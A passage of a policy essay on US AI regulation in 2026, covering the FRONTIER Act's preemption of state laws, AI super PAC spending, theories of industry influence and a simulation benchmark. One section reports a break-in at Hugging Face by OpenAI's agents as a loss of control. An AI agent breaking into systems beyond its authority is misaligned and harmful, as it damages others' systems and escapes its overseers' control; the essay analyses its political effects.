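The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the preemption clause targets. The clause also covers any state requirement that developers get approval before releasing a model, if the requirement is meant to reduce catastrophic risk, so it would rule out most state licences for frontier models. It doesn't mention taxes, data centres or liability for harm, so states could still pass a levy like Virginia's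 and perhaps a duty of care like the one in SB 1047.

The bill's wording could matter as much as its list of subjects. It forbids states to enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a state might argue that a law it passed in 2025 isn't new. The sponsors' summary suggests that they meant to cover existing laws, and courts consider what Congress intended. Courts also used to presume that Congress didn't mean to displace state law, but they stopped doing so in 2016 for statutes with an express preemption clause, according to the Congressional Research Service.

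The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. If it became law on 1 March 2027, states would lose their rules that day because the preemption clause has no later starting date. The federal system for receiving incident reports might not open until 28 August, and large developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

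### Who asked for what

Industry was divided over the June draft. Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Other industry groups opposed it, as did civil society and labour organisations, according to *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

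Objections from outside industry were mostly about preemption. The president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, said tying states' hands was "not acceptable". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court. With state officials as an organised opponent, this is much closer to Wilson's interest-group politics than to client politics.

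The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, wrote that Congress shouldn't pass the June draft but that a similar bill with narrower preemption would be an excellent first step. Seven weeks later, the sponsors had narrowed the preemption. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute, then called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, came to support the bill, and Trahan said her office had worked to address the group's concerns, according to Capitol Releases.

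This evidence is about as good as that for Anthropic's influence on SB 1047, but it points to the influence of advocacy groups, which persuaded the sponsors to give up part of what the trade groups had supported. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft would have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The July version probably wouldn't, because that law isn't about catastrophic risk.

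Companies gained from one change between June and July, when the preemption no longer expired after three years. The published statements don't show who asked for that change. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte says the bill gives developers "clear rules of the road", and Trahan promises them "a single, clear national standard".

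Five days after Rep. Lori Trahan introduced the bill, her office published praise for it from nine organisations in *What They're Saying*. None was an AI developer or a technology trade group. By September, OpenAI was backing the bill's independent audits, and Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported audits and disclosure. Developers may have come to support these duties for their own sake, or accepted them in exchange for displacing state laws. Their response to a bill with the same audits but no preemption would help to show which explanation is right.

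### One rule or fifty

The case for a national rule is strongest for rules about the models themselves. A developer usually trains one model and sells it across the country, so if a safety test satisfies Illinois but not New York, the developer has to test the model again. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year and spends $2 million a year on reports and audits for one state. Complying with fifty incompatible regimes would cost it $100 million a year, a fifth of its revenue.

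But the sponsors name only three state laws as targets, which would cost $6 million at the same price per law, or 1.2 per cent of revenue. That estimate is probably still too high, because New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. CCIA counts 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but most of these can't be rules for frontier developers.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster business adoption of AI. If preemption produced only half that revenue, the total would fall to about $320 billion. The estimate also predates the FRONTIER Act, which would displace far fewer rules, so it is a poor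 guide to what that bill would save.

Schruers argued at a panel on 1 December 2026 that companies face conflicting rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. This is a real difficulty for companies, but the FRONTIER Act wouldn't solve it, because the bill leaves states free to protect minors. The bill also wouldn't preempt most state rules on the use of AI, so much of Connecticut's SB 5 would probably survive.

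Fiefia, on the same panel, defended states as "laboratories of democracy". The federal bill is evidence for his view, because its safety frameworks, incident reports and audits all have counterparts in the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Under the 2025 moratorium, none of those states could have enforced its law, and Congress would have had much less to copy.

Fiefia also conceded that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks the FRONTIER Act covers. States have a better claim to act on those risks while Congress does nothing than they would after it passed a strong law. Even then, if the national rule proved too weak, states could not correct it, and Congress might take years to do so.

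### Trahan's move to a floor

On 19 November, after Democrats had won control of both chambers, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

A floor would address Fiefia's worry about a weak national rule, but somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective. For example, a state might require a report within 24 hours but only after a death, while the federal rule allows 72 hours but also covers near misses. Unless the final text says whether to compare whole laws or single clauses, developers and states will probably argue about it in court.

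The revision would still require developers to undergo federal audits and file reports, but it removes much of the relief from state rules that they would have received in return. They would also have to meet any stricter rule in Illinois or New York. They might support the revision anyway if they wanted federal audits for their own sake, or expected the next Congress to pass something worse.

*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued in June that preemption would need support from both parties. The election has made that harder to avoid, because full preemption now needs Democratic votes. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that a bill with a floor would have to survive a veto by President Trump, who wants light regulation. The Democrats lack the two-thirds majority needed to override it. A company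 that preferred today's three state laws to a federal law with a floor would therefore only need to persuade Trump to veto the bill.

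## When does industry get its way?

The type of policy doesn't explain every result. In 2026, Georgia's senate voted to deny future projects a tax exemption that companies had quietly won eight years earlier. Congress dropped one restriction on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025 and was close to passing a tougher one a year later. In both cases the type of policy stayed roughly the same and the politics changed. Four other conditions could explain the different results: how much attention voters pay, whether companies agree with one another, how much the industry has grown, and how much officials depend on it for information or investment.

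### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business does best on issues most voters ignore. He compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about takeovers, and managers mostly got the rules they wanted. Executive pay was different, because once it became a public controversy, politicians could win votes by standing up to managers.

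On an obscure issue, a legislator gains nothing by opposing a company and may sensibly defer to people who know the subject. Companies can afford lobbyists who follow a technical question for years, and reporters often rely on them to explain it. When voters start to care, a politician can lose votes by deferring to a company, so a company's expertise gives it less influence.

Wisconsin's data-centre exemption is the best example supporting the theory. It passed quietly in a budget package, and both candidates for governor called for its repeal once data centres had become a public issue. The best counterexample is the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected almost unanimously even though most voters had probably never heard of it. State officials recognised the threat to their authority without a public outcry, so organised opposition can sometimes make up for public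 inattention.

### The money in the 2026 elections

The congressional elections of November 2026 tested how much industry money could achieve when voters were paying attention. Two super PAC networks spent the most on AI. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and supports light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave $25 million, but he backed out of giving a second $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

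Public First wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026, according to WYSU (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised. Anthropic stipulated that its money not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The stipulation may make little difference if Anthropic's gifts pay for other work and free other donors' money for campaigns.

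NDTV Profit reported the networks' spending and results in the days after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary | About $8 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Alex Bores |

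Other published totals are lower because they count different things. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, put spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, while the two networks' totals in the table add up to at least $117 million. According to Citation Needed, the tracker counts independent expenditures, which are money that a super PAC reports spending for or against a federal candidate. Sledge's figure of $50.7 million is lower still because it covers only the two networks' spending in congressional primaries.

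State campaigns, gifts to other committees and issue advertising could explain much of the $38 million gap. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship. Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, in his successful run for Congress, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. However, the two known sums total only about $5 million, and none of these accounts itemises the rest.

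### Advertisements that avoided the subject

Much of the advertising hardly mentioned AI. In the Illinois primaries, AI and cryptocurrency groups campaigned mainly on opposing President Trump and supporting liberal policies (Fortune, 2026). An early advertisement from Leading the Future's network called a Texas Republican a "Trump conservative" who would promote American technology investment, but it didn't mention AI directly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). This fits Culpepper's theory, because a group that expected voters to share its view of AI regulation would have had good reason to campaign on that view.

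The New York race shows how hard it was to keep AI regulation out of public attention. Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, was far from the front of a crowded Democratic primary when Leading the Future made him its first target. According to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), the attack boosted his campaign. He lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026, with about 35 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39.

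It's unclear whether Leading the Future's $8 million caused Bores' defeat. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* points out that Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores also had more AI money behind him than against him.

Leading the Future may have gained little in policy either. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and on election night he said he wouldn't take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" interested in the race. Unlike Bores, he supports a moratorium on data centres. In remarks reproduced by the advocacy group Encode, former White House adviser Dean Ball said it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. The stronger case for the spending is that it might frighten other legislators away from writing similar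 bills. But Bores's defeat also mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman withdrew his second donation afterwards.

In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support a Republican senator, Darline Graham. NDTV Profit gives a figure of more than $4.1 million, which may be an earlier count or omit some of the second group's spending. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024 and had personally chosen Graham for the race, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

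Graham's defeat shows that $4.8 million wasn't enough to save a candidate in a bad year for Republicans, but it doesn't prove that voters rejected her over AI. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that a president's party typically loses seats in midterm elections, and that living costs and the war in Iran had angered voters. Republicans also lost many races that AI groups had ignored.

### Why win rates mislead

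Leading the Future had a win rate of 85 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Public First, but win rates depend partly on how safe the seats are. A committee that backed 40 certain winners and lost all eight of its close races would still have a win rate of 83 per cent. Stan cites WIRED's reporting that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Including the races its candidates were already favoured to win raises its win rate from 56 to 91 per cent, although its money could have made a difference only in the competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported the losing side.

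Campaign spending can be worthwhile even in safe seats. In a reliably Republican district, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, and a modest sum can matter more in the primary than in November. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. But Trump had already endorsed two of the three Republicans the group said it would support in one round of spending, so those two may not have needed the help.

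A donor may also care more about earning a legislator's gratitude than about swinging a close race. The results so far are mixed. Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, received nearly $600,000 from the network and stressed "preserving American innovation", much as Leading the Future does. Donalds, however, publicly supported state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. Both may have held these views before they received any money.

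### Did attention weaken the industry?

By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56 per cent called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so some of these voters may have cared about electricity bills rather than frontier models.

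The AI super PACs behaved as if attention was hurting them. Five days before the election, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters, which may have added to the industry's problem.

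But companies can lose elections without losing control of legislation. A Leading the Future spokesman pointed out after the vote that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A company that wants to block a bill therefore needs 41 senators and doesn't have to persuade the public. Public attention also tends to fade once a law passes and officials start to write definitions and testing methods. Culpepper's theory implies that companies should do better at that stage than in a public fight over a licence or a data centre.

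### When companies disagree

A united industry can tell legislators that a rule won't work, and legislators may struggle to find anyone equally expert who disagrees. If one developer says it can comply, the others' objections become less convincing. When the industry is divided, politicians on both sides also get money and public support from it.

The White House accord of September 2026 is the best evidence that agreement among companies helps industry get its way. The four developers that had split over federal testing in May all signed it, and it leaves the standards to the companies. The best counterexample is the GAIN AI Act, which Congress dropped, as Nvidia wanted, even though Microsoft and Anthropic supported it. Nvidia didn't need the rest of the industry because the administration was on its side.

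The elections show how disagreement within the industry can help supporters of regulation. Fairshake is the crypto industry's main political fund, whereas Leading the Future had to compete with a network that Anthropic helped finance. Molly White told WYSU that the antagonism between the two AI groups "really mirrors the corporate competition" between OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies can also be divided internally, as Brockman's withdrawn donation shows.

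Companies that disagree about one measure may still agree about another. Leading the Future and Public First differ mainly over how strict federal rules should be and whether they should override state laws, but their donors may still agree about taxes. In April 2026, Bores proposed taxing AI use and equity in frontier developers to pay workers whom AI displaced, and Public First still spent $15 million on him. That suggests Public First didn't see the tax as a reason to abandon him, but it doesn't show that Anthropic supports the tax.

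A split can also narrow the debate. NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoting AI and funded largely by the tech industry. A legislator who heard only from these two sides might think the choice was between a strict federal reporting rule and a weak one, and never consider a public stake in developers or a limit on training.

### A race against the industry's growth

Legislators may do better to act while an industry is young and politically weak, but they know least about it then. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes this as a race between policymakers and a new interest group. Policymakers mostly learn about a technology's harms by watching people use it, so they learn faster as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry political power, which it can use to stop them from acting on what they learn. Policymakers succeed if they identify the right rule while they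 can still pass it.

Suppose legislators need to see ten serious incidents before they know what rule to write, and there are two incidents a year. They will know in five years. If the industry becomes able to block the rule after four years, they will be a year too late. Slowing the industry's growth by half wouldn't necessarily help, because it could delay the tenth incident until the tenth year and the industry's ability to block the rule until the eighth, and the legislators would still be too late.

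They can instead try to learn faster. An incident-reporting rule helps if it makes companies disclose near misses, because legislators then don't have to wait for ten disasters. Callander concentrates on stopping market power from turning into political power. One option is to give an independent agency authority over AI early, since a later legislature would need a large majority to take it away. But the Senate's 60-vote requirement also makes the agency hard to create.

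Callander also suggests separating parts of the industry, so that the companies with the most money aren't the ones with the most employees and public sympathy. Companies could then compete in politics as well as in the market, and might reveal private information while lobbying against each other. But Callander and Li found in earlier theoretical work that more market competition makes it harder for a policymaker to get companies to reveal what they know about potential harms. A developer may therefore expose a rival's weak safety plan in a hearing while hiding its own worrying test results.

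Market competition can also suffer. The first companies to succeed are usually the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their products. Later entrants then have a reason to copy the established technology instead of trying something different. For example, if a safety standard assumed that a developer could always withdraw its model, a company that intended to release open models might change its plans.

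The best evidence that acting early is an advantage is that developers published voluntary safety frameworks before most legislators knew what to ask for, and SB 53 largely turned that practice into law. The best contrary evidence is that Virginia passed its levy on data centres and Illinois required audits, even though developers had far more money for politics in 2026 than in 2023.

Callander's own account helps to explain this. He says that an industry's political power depends on how many voters it employs or reaches, where they live, how sympathetic the public is, and how much money it has. AI companies gained money while losing public sympathy. He calls cryptocurrency an alarming example because it became the largest political contributor in 2024, but that industry has also had setbacks. Its main bill, the CLARITY Act, stalled in the Senate in September 2026 for lack of 60 votes, according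 to IBTimes UK.

### Could governments lose the ability to act?

Political weakness can be temporary, since voters can replace a legislature that refuses to regulate. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may also lose the practical ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to frontier development. He starts from a regime that bans training above a set amount of compute and monitors large groups of chips, then lists 15 ways it could become unworkable.

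Only one of the 15 is the influence of AI companies, and Barnett rates it as reversible. He rates five others as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training such a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but running it might take only a few, so a government couldn't easily find everybody who had a copy.

Better training methods cause a slower version of the same problem. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model took 10^27 operations to train today and the factor was 3, an equally capable one would take about 3.7 × 10^25 operations in three years. It would then be below California's threshold of 10^26 without anyone having lobbied to change the law.

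If Barnett is right, a company that delays a rule for three years may gain much more than three years without it. He proposes tracking chips and requiring reports on AI capabilities now, so that governments keep the option of stricter measures. This partly addresses Callander's problem, because officials don't need to know the right final rule before they start tracking chips. But Barnett acknowledges that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That makes his warning hard to disprove, and it could justify acting early even if the danger turned out to be distant.

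### Needing what companies have

Officials who need a company's investment may drop a measure that would drive it away. The best example is Virginia, where technology companies protected their tax exemption for years by threatening to build elsewhere. Officials who rely on a company for information may also accept its account of what is practical. The best example of this is Nvidia, which said it might not be feasible to track chips and later announced its own tracking software.

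The best counterexample is the November ballot measures on data centres. Voters approved nearly all the proposed limits, even though many of the projects would have brought local tax revenue. Dependence on a company's investment apparently gives it less power when people can see how the project would hurt them. It may also matter who decides, since a governor gets credit for a billion-dollar project but, unlike the residents who vote on it, doesn't have to live next to it.

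Voters can stop construction with a ballot measure, but they can't as easily end regulators' dependence on developers for information, such as whether a model can write a computer virus. Legislators could reduce that dependence by giving officials the power to inspect developers' systems.

### After the Hugging Face breach

A serious incident can change several of these conditions at once. It makes voters pay attention, gives officials information that companies might have kept to themselves, and can divide the industry. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a good test of this because it involved a leading developer and the loss of control that safety advocates had warned about.

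| | Position before the breach | Position afterwards | Could the breach explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A voluntary federal partnership and relief from state laws, in 2025 | Mandatory national rules, in September 2026 | Partly, though OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public |
| FRONTIER Act | A June draft with audits and incident reports | A November revision with wider incident reporting | Not the audits, but possibly the wider reporting |
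| White House | Voluntary testing by federal agencies, in June | A voluntary accord with outside auditors, in September | Possibly, though the government gained no power to stop a release |

Of the changes that followed the breach, OpenAI's change of position is the most likely to have been caused by it. The breach publicly demonstrated the jump in capabilities that OpenAI gave as its reason. But the timing alone doesn't show whether OpenAI acted out of embarrassment, sincere concern or commercial interest. The FRONTIER Act was revised after Democrats had won Congress, which explains the revision at least as well as the breach four months earlier does.

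There is less evidence that the breach affected levies. Casar's token tax came after the breach but deals with unemployment, and Sanders's bill came before it. A cyber incident gives legislators an obvious reason to demand reports and security checks, but hardly any reason to tax electricity.

No federal licensing or reporting law had followed the Hugging Face breach by early December. Companies may benefit from this delay if voters turn to other subjects before Congress acts. The accord may also have reduced pressure for a law by giving politicians something to announce. A later incident that injured people would be a stronger test, because this breach damaged computer systems.

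### What can a simulation show?

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui et al., 2026) claims that public support and cost to industry together determine whether an effective AI rule becomes law. On this account, a popular rule that costs companies little should pass, while an expensive rule that few people care about should fail. This would combine Culpepper's point about salience with Wilson's about concentrated costs.

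The claim comes from a pilot simulation in the paper's appendix. Language models play politicians, voters, companies and security agencies, each with its own incentives, and generate their reactions to a proposal. Another model, playing the government, estimates the probability that the proposal will become law. Le and colleagues ran the simulation on two proposals, a licence requirement for training frontier models and a reporting requirement for large training runs.

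| Simulated conditions | Chance that the licence passes | Chance that the reporting rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a niche issue | 8% | 18% |
| After an attack on a power grid | 82% | 82% |
| High unemployment that people blame on AI | 72% | 72% |
| A shrinking economy that relies on AI for growth | 8% | 72% |
| Before an election | 18% | 62% |

Le and colleagues describe these as scenario estimates, not predictions about the real world. In these scenarios, a disaster eliminates the difference between the two measures, while a recession makes it much larger. The results suggest that industry cost may matter less when voters fear for their safety than when they worry about growth, a hypothesis worth testing.

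The evidence from real measures is thin. Le and colleagues used polls to score 11 measures for public concern, and coded each one's cost to industry. All three measures with high concern and low cost became law. They cover election deepfakes, robocalls with AI voices and non-consensual AI images, and mostly restrict people who misuse AI, so they cost frontier developers little. Four of the five high-cost measures failed.

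The type of rule is hard to separate from its cost, because the sample has no cheap licensing requirement and no expensive ban on deepfakes. The polls are also an imperfect measure of salience, since people can tell a pollster that deepfakes worry them and never think about the subject when they vote. The coding of cost is imperfect too, because a rule may look expensive partly because companies have complained about it.

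In a larger test, the model predicted the results of 48 real decisions with 77 per cent accuracy. It did much better on cases with clear incentives (95 per cent) than on hard ones (66 per cent). Language models may have memorised famous results, so Le and colleagues also tested it on eight invented cases and five real ones with the incentives reversed. The model gave the expected answer each time. This shows that its predictions follow the incentives in the description, but not that real politicians follow those incentives.

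In the paper's main benchmark, a forecast that used only the jurisdiction scored 0.86 for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to getting the adopted and the failed measures right. A language model that read the bill scored 0.80, and adding earlier political events raised this to 0.89. At least in this collection of measures, jurisdiction was therefore a better predictor of adoption than the text of the bill.

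Counting real bills by type would be a more direct test. Le and colleagues identify 558 AI-related bills in Congress since 2015, of which 14 (2.5 per cent) became law, but they don't separate taxes, licences, reporting rules and compute allocation. Most bills of every kind fail, many without any company having to oppose them. Even with that breakdown, then, a low success rate for taxes would be little evidence of industry influence unless it was clearly lower than the rate for similar bills of other kinds.

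Simulations can contribute more if researchers record their predictions before the results are known. Le and colleagues have kept 68 dated predictions about pending measures and plan to score these predictions after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.
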